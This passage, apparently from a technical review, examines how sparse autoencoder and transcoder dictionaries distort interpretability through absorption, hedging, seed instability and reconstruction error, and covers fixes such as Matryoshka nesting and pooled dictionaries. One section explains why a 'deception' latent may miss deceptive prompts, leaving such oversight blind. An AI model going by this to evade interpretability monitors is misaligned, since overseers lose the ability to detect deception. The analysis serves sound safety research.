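The decoder directions provide a little more evidence, because an absorbing latent points partly the same way as its parent, but at best they narrow the search to a shortlist of candidates. In the Gemma Scope dictionary with the "short" latent, the expected cosine similarity between the absorbing latent and its parent is about 0.07. Around six of 16,384 random directions in that space would reach 0.07 by chance. About 1,200 would reach 0.03, the similarity for a weaker absorbing latent. Real latents also overlap because their meanings are related, so the true numbers are probably higher.

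### Going back to the model

In ordinary practice, later steps use more than the dictionary's outputs. Computing an error node requires the original activation, and researchers train probes on activations and test circuits by running the model.

Raw activations are not enough, however, because the dictionary was trained on billions of them and still ended up with absorbed latents. The activation for "short" is the same vector whether the model treats it as two features or as one direction of its own. The error node does not help either, because absorption leaves the total reconstruction unchanged. Training ignored how the later layers respond. *A is for Absorption* used this information in its ablations on "short", which are good evidence for the general rule, but the researchers knew in advance which direction to remove from the latent.

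Interventions on latents are less informative without such a direction. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether a latent is necessary for its concept, whether activating it alone is sufficient, and whether its effects are specific to the concept. On "short", ablating the absorbed "starts with S" latent changes nothing, so it fails the necessity test. Barez and colleagues say such a failure suggests that the concept has other, redundant latents, which is roughly right here but doesn't identify them. The specificity test may not reveal that the "short" latent has absorbed the feature. Ablating this latent also weakens the answer "S", but an analyst would expect the same result from a latent that represented only the word, since "short" starts with S.

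Another approach is to change the model and keep the dictionary fixed. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edit one fact in Gemma-2-2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and use the same cross-layer transcoder to compare attribution graphs before and after the edit. Since they chose the edit, they know what changed in the model without relying on any latent's label. In principle, the comparison could therefore reveal a mislabeled latent that carries an absorbed feature.

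Across 500 edits, the raw comparison counted about 96% of the nodes in the edited model's graph as strengthened, which is far too many. When Friedman and Song kept only changes larger than 99% of those on prompts about unedited facts, 14% remained. They also tested the selected latents as groups in the unedited model, on 24 edits. Activating the top 5% of the newly appeared latents, chosen without the filter, raised the new answer's logit by about 10, compared with about 6 for the same number of latents chosen by their influence in the graph. Their selection was hardly better than influence alone at suppressing the old answer.

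The method can only find latents that are in the dictionary. On prompts about the edited fact, the share of influence from input to output that the transcoder explained fell by about 0.3. Friedman and Song think the error nodes accounted for what the transcoder could no longer represent. Fine-tuning the transcoder on the edited model did not fix this.

### Where outside information comes from

Labels are the simplest source of outside information, and they can cover more than spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the absorption test in dictionaries for GPT-2, using labelled families of concepts as well as first letters. Nearly all other published tests on text have used spelling.

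WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind, has labels for far more concepts. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues used it to build families, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, and measured whether the decoder directions in Pythia-160M dictionaries match the parent better than the children. The families differed in the order their theory predicts, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 on held-out families. Groups with randomly substituted children did not reproduce this result in 500 draws.

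Their result, though, shows structure in families of latents rather than in individual latents. They had planned to score each latent on each prompt, but those scores depended mostly on the size of the family. Adding a child's direction to the model's activations raised the parent category's logits as much as adding the parent's own direction did. They also use "absorption" to mean that children merge into their parent, so their measure does not count cases where a parent latent does not fire.

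The premise that later steps add no outside information holds best for concepts that nobody has thought to label. Without a name for the concept, a researcher can't collect examples for a probe or choose a fact to edit. If a latent fires on part of the concept, the texts that activate it give the researcher a starting point, but if the concept appears only inside other latents, the researcher may have no reason to look for it.

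### Information moved and information lost

Absorption moves information from one latent to another without destroying it. If a researcher has a probe direction $p$ of unit length, they can divide the absorbing latent's edge into a part along $p$ and a remainder:

$$a_c\,(d_c\cdot r_t)=a_c\,(d_c\cdot p)(p\cdot r_t)+a_c\,(d'_c\cdot r_t),\qquad d'_c=d_c-(d_c\cdot p)\,p .$$

Here $a_c$ is the absorbing latent's activation, $d_c$ is its decoder direction and $r_t$ is the target's readout. The formula applies the projection from the ablation on "short" to an edge. In the earlier example of an exception to the first-letter rule, full absorption gave the child latent an edge of 0. The formula splits that 0 into 3 along "starts with S" and −3 for the word itself, which recovers both the rule and the exception. The researcher can then assign the 3 to a separate "starts with S" node. To correct that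 node's incoming edges, they can replace the parent latent's encoder direction with $p$, which removes the false inhibition from "short".

The correction depends on the accuracy of the probe. If the model's own directions for "short" and "starts with S" overlap, the formula will assign some of the word's contribution to the first letter even when there is no absorption. The correction also has to be repeated for every absorbed concept, since the "short" latent may contain "ends with T" as well.

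Errors in the dictionary's reconstruction are harder to repair. Two activations with the same latents have the same reconstruction, even if their errors differ, so the latents alone can't distinguish them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies these errors, which it calls dark matter, in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

A researcher who has the original activation can compute the whole error by subtracting the dictionary's reconstruction, but still has to find out what the error contains. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from activations to errors, which predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. They think the predictable part includes features that the dictionary has not yet learned, because it shrinks as dictionaries grow. In the middle layers, the unpredicted part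 stayed roughly constant across dictionary sizes at a fixed L0, so a larger dictionary may never recover it.

Engels and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors, or to explain them with other dictionaries. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the outputs of dictionaries for the preceding components predicted only 6% to 10% of the error's variance. Choosing the latents' activations with a slower, more accurate method, while keeping the decoder fixed, reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%. New SAEs trained on the two parts of the error left 54% of the variance unexplained for the predictable part and 59% for the rest.

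### Why good labels miss silence

A latent's label usually comes from the texts on which it fires most strongly. If the "starts with S" latent never fires on "short", that word is never among its examples, and the latent gets the same label it would get if it did fire there. *A is for Absorption* points out that most studies look only at such examples, and that several more rigorous ones measure only precision. Absorption instead lowers recall, because the latent fails to fire on some words that fit its label.

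Scoring the labels does little to solve this. Paulo and Belrose tested each label on 100 texts that activated the latent and 100 that did not. The second group will rarely include texts where the latent missed the concept. Suppose that 1% of texts contain a concept and the latent misses a fifth of them. If researchers draw the inactive texts at random, about 0.2% of them will contain the concept, and a sample of 100 will include no missed cases 82% of the time. When a missed case does appear, it counts as only one error out of 200.

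Orphan latents can score well on the same test because it compares a label with the latent's own firing pattern. Any pattern that is easy to describe can therefore pass, even if only one training run produced it.

### Searching for holes without labels

A better test would present the latent with new cases and check whether it fails to activate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, do this without naming the concept. They collect 15 texts that activate a latent, ask a language model to write ten similar ones, and define the latent's sensitivity as the fraction of new texts that activate it. The outside information comes from the language model's inference about what the original texts have in common.

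They tested 2,061 latents from a million-latent Gemma Scope dictionary. Of the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were good imitations, they asked people to rate 62 that had failed to activate their latents. The raters found 79% of these indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, as expected if absorption were partly responsible.

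The test detects large holes well but often misses small ones. A latent that randomly misses 5% of its concept would still fire on all ten texts 60% of the time, and the test can detect a hole at one particular word only if the language model uses that word. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude nearly 80% of the latents they sampled from the large dictionary, because these fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Low sensitivity also doesn't show whether another latent fires on the missing cases instead.

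*A is for Absorption* suggests looking for the mismatch that absorption creates between a parent latent's encoder and decoder directions. Their cosine similarity is 0.71 at full absorption into one child. With 20 absorbed children it would be about 0.22, which should be easy to spot. But at a degree of absorption of 0.36 the similarity is 0.94, the same as the median *HiPACE* reports for a group of latents in a Pythia-160M dictionary, so a mismatch of that size is not unusual.

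One could also search for two latents that have similar effects on later layers but never fire on the same token. After absorption, the "starts with S" and "short" latents fit this description. Suppose a second dictionary, at a later layer, has separate, undistorted latents for the letter and the word. Ablating the first dictionary's "short" latent would change both of them, while ablating its "starts with S" latent would change only the letter latent. This shared effect on the letter latent would identify the pair. But if the second dictionary has the same absorption, each ablation changes a different latent and the shared effect disappears.

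This did not work when researchers tried it on Gemma-2-2B with two Gemma Scope dictionaries. The similarity scores did not separate into two groups, and pairs that looked like absorption turned up at both ends of the range. Some candidates were latents for single words. Latents for "Barack" and "Obama", for instance, would never fire on the same token and would have similar effects, yet neither has absorbed anything from the other. The Gemma Scope dictionaries also share a random seed, which may have made the two more likely to contain the same holes.

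### Grouping latents and comparing dictionaries

Grouping repairs splitting fairly well if the analyst recognises the parts and pruning has not already removed them. But an analyst can only group nodes that are in the graph, and on a prompt containing "short", there is no "starts with S" node to group.

Automatic grouping by description can even make absorption harder to notice. Patel and colleagues instruct their language model to prefer specific names over broad categories, so an absorbing latent will probably end up in a group called "short". They also tell the model to put weak or isolated latents in a category called "Ungrouped", and the first groups come from the 50 most influential latents, so a concept divided into many weak latents could easily be left out.

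Grouping latents by causal effect has a better chance of putting "short" and "starts with S" together, because both promote the letter S across many prompts. As with the label-free search, though, latents with similar effects need not share a concept. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups latents by their responses to related prompts. Its rules would probably separate an absorbed parent from its child, because the two fire in different places. The method compares its groups with random sets that have the same number of latents at each layer and are drawn from outside all the groups. This is a good test of whether a group does more than any other set of influential latents, but it can't show that a latent is missing from the group.

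Training more dictionaries gives a researcher several chances to find a missing latent, but these chances are not independent, because a common word is likely to get its own latent in every run. If they were independent, and each dictionary absorbed "short" with a probability of 40%, all nine in a set would do so only about once in 4,000 times. Barez and colleagues recommend trying several types of dictionary and trusting the findings they share. This helps against accidents of training, but all the usual types reward sparsity, so they can all contain the same mistake.

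When dictionaries disagree, the researcher still needs a way to choose between them. Suppose a latent fires on 100 texts and its closest match in another dictionary fires on those and 20 more. The first latent may wrongly miss those 20, or the second may wrongly fire on them. If the concept is a word's first letter, anyone can decide by looking at the texts. If the concept has no clear definition, the comparison shows only that the two dictionaries differ.

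### Claims of presence and claims of absence

These limits matter less for claims that a mechanism is present. To support such a claim, a researcher can find a latent, predict how removing or strengthening it will change the output, and run the model with that change. If the prediction is correct, something along the latent's direction affects the output. The latent may be mislabeled, and the model may have other routes to the same answer, but a feature missing elsewhere in the dictionary doesn't invalidate the result.

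A researcher who claims that no deceptive mechanism is active on a prompt has nothing to ablate. The claim relies on the relevant latents being inactive, and therefore on their recall. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of features would let researchers verify that "a model will never lie", which is a claim of absence on every possible input.

Suppose that deception occurs on 1% of prompts and that a "deception" latent has no false positives. If the latent is active on 80% of deceptive prompts, finding it inactive lowers the probability of deception from 1% to about 0.2%. If it is active on half of them, the probability falls only to about 0.5%. Repeating the check on more prompts helps if the misses are independent, since a latent with 80% recall would miss ten deceptive prompts in a row about once in ten million times. But absorption tends to produce the same miss every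 time. If a more specific latent for deception in financial advice is active in place of the general one, the general latent could miss ten such prompts in a row.

The activity that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, its error, is a further problem for such claims. When Engels and colleagues left out either part of the error, the model's predictions got worse roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The error therefore affects the model's output, and a mechanism could operate within it without activating any latent.

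Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable than dictionaries for specific concepts. A probe for deception would avoid the gaps caused by training for sparsity, but it could still miss kinds of deception unlike its training examples. If neither the probe nor a dictionary latent for deception activates, that is better evidence that deception is absent than either result alone, as long as the two do not fail on the same cases.

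The table shows how far the methods available after training can go with each distortion.

| Distortion | Detect | Locate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption of a labelled concept | Yes, with a probe | Often, by ablating latents with and without the probe direction | Approximately, by dividing edges along the probe direction |
| Absorption of an unlabelled concept | Sometimes, if a latent for it exists and the hole is large | No reliable method | No |
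| Splitting | Often, from labels or a smaller dictionary | Yes, if the parts are recognisable | Yes, by adding edges before pruning |
| Seed instability | Yes, by training again with another seed | Yes, by matching latents | No, because a mismatch does not show which dictionary is right |
| Reconstruction error | Yes, from error nodes | To a layer and token, but not to a concept | Only in part, and only with the original activations |

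## Training dictionaries that absorb less or vary less

Later steps can repair so little that the alternative is to train a better dictionary. For absorption, that means changing the loss or restricting the weights. Seed instability has other causes, and fixing one problem can make the other worse.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

An absorbed parent latent has an encoder that subtracts the child's direction and a decoder that doesn't. The simplest remedy ties the encoder and decoder weights, $W_{\text{in}}=W_{\text{out}}^{\top}$, which rules out this mismatch. In the toy model with four features, where an ordinary SAE showed absorption, a tied SAE learned every feature correctly. It did the same with ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions have to overlap, but it no longer reconstructed the activations perfectly. An untied encoder can subtract interference from overlapping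 features, which a tied one cannot do without changing its decoder too.

These tests covered only toy models, and tying doesn't fully remove the incentive to absorb. Suppose a tied dictionary has the latents

$$d_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(f_1-f_2),\qquad d_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(f_1+f_2),$$

where $f_1$ is the parent's direction and $f_2$ the child's. The first latent is silent when both features are present, just like an absorbed parent latent. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the L1 penalty is $\sqrt2$ whether or not the child is present. The correct dictionary has a penalty of 1 without the child and 2 with it, or $1+q$ on average, where $q$ is the fraction of the parent's occurrences that include the child. The rotated dictionary is therefore cheaper when $q$ exceeds about 0.41. In the toy model $q$ was 0.2. No single word makes up 41% of the words that start with S, so this particular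 failure is unlikely for first letters, but a concept with one dominant special case could still suffer from it.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries at once, each consisting of the first $m$ latents. Leaving aside a term that keeps latents from going permanently silent, the loss is

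$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m}\lVert h-\hat h_m\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. The early latents contribute to every reconstruction, so they tend to learn general concepts, while later ones can specialise.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the "short" latent has absorbed a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction, the smallest dictionary can't reconstruct that fraction, so its squared error on "short" rises by $\delta^2$. With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ on each of two nested dictionaries, absorption also lowers the total penalty by about $2\lambda\delta$. The net change in loss, $\delta^2-2\lambda\delta$, is lowest at $\delta=\lambda$, so with a weak penalty the "short" latent should absorb only a small fraction of the parent's direction. An ordinary SAE has no such error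 term, so nothing in this example prevents full absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues found this difference in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its general latent for female words still fired on the name.

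They also trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with BatchTopK dictionaries trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the results were as follows:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Nesting therefore greatly reduced both absorption and splitting, for a small loss in reconstruction and about 50% more training time. Some loss is expected, because a general latent that stays active takes up one of the 40 places that another latent could have used. But Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs at an L0 above 200. Nested dictionaries were better at removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier in Gemma-2-2B, but not in Pythia-160M.

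The choice of nested sizes also limits the protection against absorption. Bussmann and colleagues used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, so more than half of the latents belong only to the full dictionary. If a parent and its child are both among those latents, no smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the parent without the child, and the loss does not penalize absorption. The spelling test would probably not detect this, because first letters are common enough to get early latents. Sampling the sizes at random during training should protect more pairs, but fixed sizes scored slightly better on the evaluations. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also starts from the view that some of these faults, including redundant latents, remain after nesting.

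### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow by design, so nesting also brings back feature hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents mixes related features into a single latent.

Reconstruction error alone determines how much mixing to expect. Take a dictionary with a single latent, whose encoder and decoder both have the direction $\cos\theta\,f_1+\sin\theta\,f_2$. Its squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ when the parent occurs alone and $1-\sin2\theta$ when both features occur. If these cases have probabilities $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$, the expected error is lowest at

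$$\tan2\theta=\frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}.$$

Chanin and colleagues used probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 in their single-latent experiment. The formula gives $\tan\theta\approx0.24$, which matches the quarter of the child's direction that they found in the trained latent. Better optimisation can't remove this mixture, because it has the lowest error a single latent can achieve. A stronger L1 penalty didn't remove it either. The child never occurs without the parent, so adding its direction doesn't make the latent fire more often.

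Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. When Chanin and colleagues made the second feature less likely to occur with the first, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature. When the features were positively correlated but could occur separately, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing.

Hedging in a language-model dictionary can be measured by adding 64 latents to the trained dictionary and continuing training. If an old latent was hedging, part of its decoder direction should move to a new latent. The measure is how far the old decoder directions shift along the new ones, minus their shift along 64 random directions to allow for chance. Absorption shouldn't affect this measure, because it changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

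In tests on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much more severe at 4,096 latents and below, but still present at the largest size. The smallest nested dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 latents, well within the more severe range.

Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two problems by changing how much each nested dictionary counts in the loss. This gave cleaner latents, but some absorption and some hedging remained. We can see why by giving the inner dictionary's loss a weight of $\beta$ in the two-feature example. Absorption now stops at $\delta=\lambda(1+\beta)/2\beta$. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the amount of mixing follows from

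$$\tan2\theta=\frac{2\beta p_{11}}{(1+\beta)p_{10}}.$$

With the same probabilities as before, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 reduces the child's direction in the parent latent from 12% to 5% of the parent's, but raises absorption from $\lambda$ to $2.5\lambda$, and no positive weight removes both problems.

In an attribution graph, hedging would produce weak false edges instead of the missing nodes that absorption causes. A "starts with S" latent that includes some of the "short" direction would contribute a little to anything that responds to "short", even when the word in the prompt is "sand". Pruning would remove many of these edges, so a little hedging is probably less harmful to circuit analysis than full absorption.

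### The wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed in toy models that a dictionary of the right size can still learn wrong latents if its L0 is wrong. Nesting doesn't obviously solve this, because each nested dictionary still has a limit on active latents.

Raising L0 is an easy way to reduce absorption, but in Zhang and colleagues' TopK dictionaries it also made the main latents less precise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between their evaluations, not as an estimate of how many features a model uses on a token. Nobody knows that number for a real model, so researchers can't simply set L0 to match it.

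### Penalising overlap between latents

An absorbing latent's decoder direction is similar to the parent's, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.71. A penalty on similar decoder directions discourages this. *C2R* (2026) describes OrtSAE as applying such a penalty uniformly to the decoder weights.

A penalty of this kind may reduce absorption without eliminating it. If it grows with the square of the similarity, a small amount of absorption $\delta$ raises it in proportion to $\delta^2$ but lowers the L1 penalty in proportion to $\delta$, so a little absorption still reduces the total loss. The penalty also applies to similarity that doesn't come from absorption. If the model represents two related concepts with similar directions, pushing their latents apart makes the latents less accurate.

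*C2R* argues that a uniform penalty can destroy latents for rare features early in training, and penalises patterns in the latents' activations instead. Its derivation assumes that the main latent has far more total squared activation than the latent it is paired with. The required condition held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs tested, and the exceptions were mostly pairs with very little absorption. Adding the C2R penalty to OrtSAE's decoder penalty gave further improvements.

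*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises a different overlap, between the encoder of one latent and the decoder of another. This penalty would miss absorption altogether. For the family of absorbed weights in the earlier proof,

$$e_1\cdot d_2=(f_1-\delta f_2)\cdot(f_2+\delta f_1)=\delta-\delta=0,$$

and $e_2\cdot d_1$ is zero too, so the penalty is the same at every degree of absorption. The design's loss has another term that is more likely to help. It requires the general latents to reconstruct the activation without the specific ones, much as a Matryoshka SAE does.

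### Making dictionaries agree across seeds

None of these methods was designed to make dictionaries agree across seeds. The simplest way to do that is to return to the L1 penalty, which gave Gerasimov and colleagues their most stable GPT-2 dictionaries but worse reconstruction. The cost is clearer when we compare dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well:

| Dictionary | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
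|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |

The ReLU dictionary needs almost three times as many active latents as TopK to reconstruct equally well, so an unpruned graph would have almost three times as many nodes. It would probably also have more absorption, since ReLU dictionaries did worst on that measure in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison.

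HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well under several limits on the number of active latents. This probably rules out some solutions that different seeds would otherwise reach. At an L0 of 64, it had about a third as many unstable latents as the TopK dictionary with similar reconstruction. BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch instead of to each token, was no more stable than TopK.

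Gerasimov and colleagues also changed how the loss measures error. Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, perhaps because they lie in directions along which the activations vary little. If $r$ is the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, the loss

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}r$$

is the usual squared error at $\alpha=0$ and gives more weight to those directions as $\alpha$ increases. (Here $\lambda$ only keeps the matrix invertible.) Larger values of $\alpha$ reduced instability but made the reconstruction substantially worse.

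Archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) developed for image models, tie the latents' directions to representative points in the training data. Since the data are the same in every run, this should limit the influence of the random starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from this method on text. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* orders the latents and trains progressively larger groups of them, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation. This resembles a Matryoshka SAE, so it might also reduce absorption, but it should also be subject to hedging.

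Another approach is to train several dictionaries and combine them. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) does this either by bagging, which combines independently trained dictionaries, or by boosting, which trains them in sequence. In an attribution graph, a latent that five bagged dictionaries all learn would appear five times. If the ensemble averages their reconstructions, each copy would have a fifth of the original edge weight, and pruning could remove all five.

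Gerasimov and colleagues avoid such copies by pooling the decoder directions from several runs and discarding any whose similarity to one already in the pool is 0.7 or more. They build a new dictionary from the 16,384 directions that recur most often and train it on about 2 million tokens, compared with 1 billion for each original. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents. It scored slightly higher on label quality (0.850 against 0.818) and on classification with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656), but slightly lower on two tests of whether different concepts have separate latents.

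This is the best result so far for combining stability with reconstruction, but the method requires several full training runs. A modest number was enough for GPT-2. For a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma-2-9B, even four runs would take roughly 15,000 H100 hours, based on the figure that Barez and colleagues give. The method might also be less useful for TopK transcoders. Most of the latents that recur in smaller TopK transcoders match a neuron, so a pooled dictionary would mainly contain directions that researchers can already read from the model's weights.

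Shabalin and Piotrowski use that overlap by starting each latent's encoder at a neuron's input direction, with a little noise, instead of at random. In a transcoder with about 262,000 latents, the share whose encoders had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training also converged faster and left fewer latents that never fire. Two runs that start this way should agree more, though part of the agreement would come from the shared starting point rather than from training.

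### Reproducible latents can still be wrong

It is easy to make training runs agree without making their dictionaries more accurate. Using the same seed every time would make all the dictionaries identical, including their mistakes. Standard evaluations might not detect those mistakes, because Shi and colleagues noted that dictionaries that stay close to their random starting directions can also score well.

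Absorption can recur across seeds because the same training incentive produces it in every run. The usual stability test wouldn't detect it, because the test compares decoder directions and absorption leaves the parent latent's direction unchanged. A "starts with S" latent that never fires on "short" could therefore reappear in all 96 runs and count as perfectly stable. Hedging is just as reproducible, because the single-latent calculation has only one best mixture, which every successful run should reach.

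Pooling could increase or reduce absorption. Suppose nine out of ten dictionaries absorb "starts with S" into "short" and one does not. All ten decoders contain the same parent direction, so the pooled dictionary includes it whichever encoder was right, and the final training uses a loss that favours absorption. But many latents for particular words and spellings don't recur across dictionaries, and leaving them out removes places where absorption could happen. Gerasimov and colleagues don't report absorption scores for the pooled dictionary, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

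Reproducibility is still useful, because an analyst can't rely on a single dictionary for a conclusion that changes with the seed. Even a conclusion that holds across seeds needs a test against the model or an independent probe.

### Using neurons instead

Researchers can avoid all three distortions in their usual form by using a model's MLP neurons instead of training a dictionary. The neurons have no separate seed or dictionary size, and ordinary models are trained without a sparsity penalty on them. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) as showing that circuits built from neurons can, in some settings, be as sparse and faithful as circuits built from learned latents.

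Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons preserved next-token predictions better than transcoders did, but this advantage depended on a trained linear correction. Without it, the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B reconstructed the MLP's output worse than a constant guess would have. Adding more learned terms improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match the model's predictions and the transcoders apparently received no such tuning.

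Neurons do much worse on specific concepts, as the test on two-word phrases showed. A standard classification score would have hidden this failure, because the chosen neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, meaning they were almost always more active on a text with the phrase than on one without it. Mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons, may be better suited to this approach. In Gemma 4 26B, the text that most activated the best neuron contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost none in Gemma 3 4B.

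A neuron graph can also be hard to label. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", the relevant units at layer 22 were three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder had latents specific to red, each combining two to four neurons. An analyst who uses neurons therefore avoids missing or misleading latents, but may find it unclear what a neuron does on a given prompt.

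### What researchers have tested on circuits

Neurons are the only one of these alternatives with much evidence from circuits. Besides the circuit for distress, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the transcoder latents that match those neurons reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. This confirms that the directions shared by the latents and neurons affect the model's answer, but it doesn't show that a neuron graph would be complete.

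The evidence for the other remedies comes mostly from toy models and dictionary benchmarks. The usual benchmark for absorption is the first-letter task, which *Tree SAE* (2026), another hierarchical design, also uses. A method could do well on this task by preventing absorption for 26 very common concepts, even if rarer ones remain vulnerable to it.

Matryoshka SAEs have also done well in ablation tests. In one, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to recognise professions on data where profession and gender are correlated. They then remove a few gender-related latents and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. The test extends a method from Marks and colleagues' work on circuits. Matryoshka SAEs did best on it at the usual values of L0, which suggests that their latents separate concepts well. However, the test measures the effect on a classifier and doesn't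 show how the language model uses the latents.

Attribution graphs would need nested transcoders, which are feasible to train. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one with 262,144 latents on Qwen 3 4B, with nested sizes starting at 20,480. Their work with it on the two-word phrases did not measure absorption. No one appears to have compared graphs from nested and ordinary transcoders on the same prompts, so we don't know whether a "starts with S" node would return to the circuit for "short".
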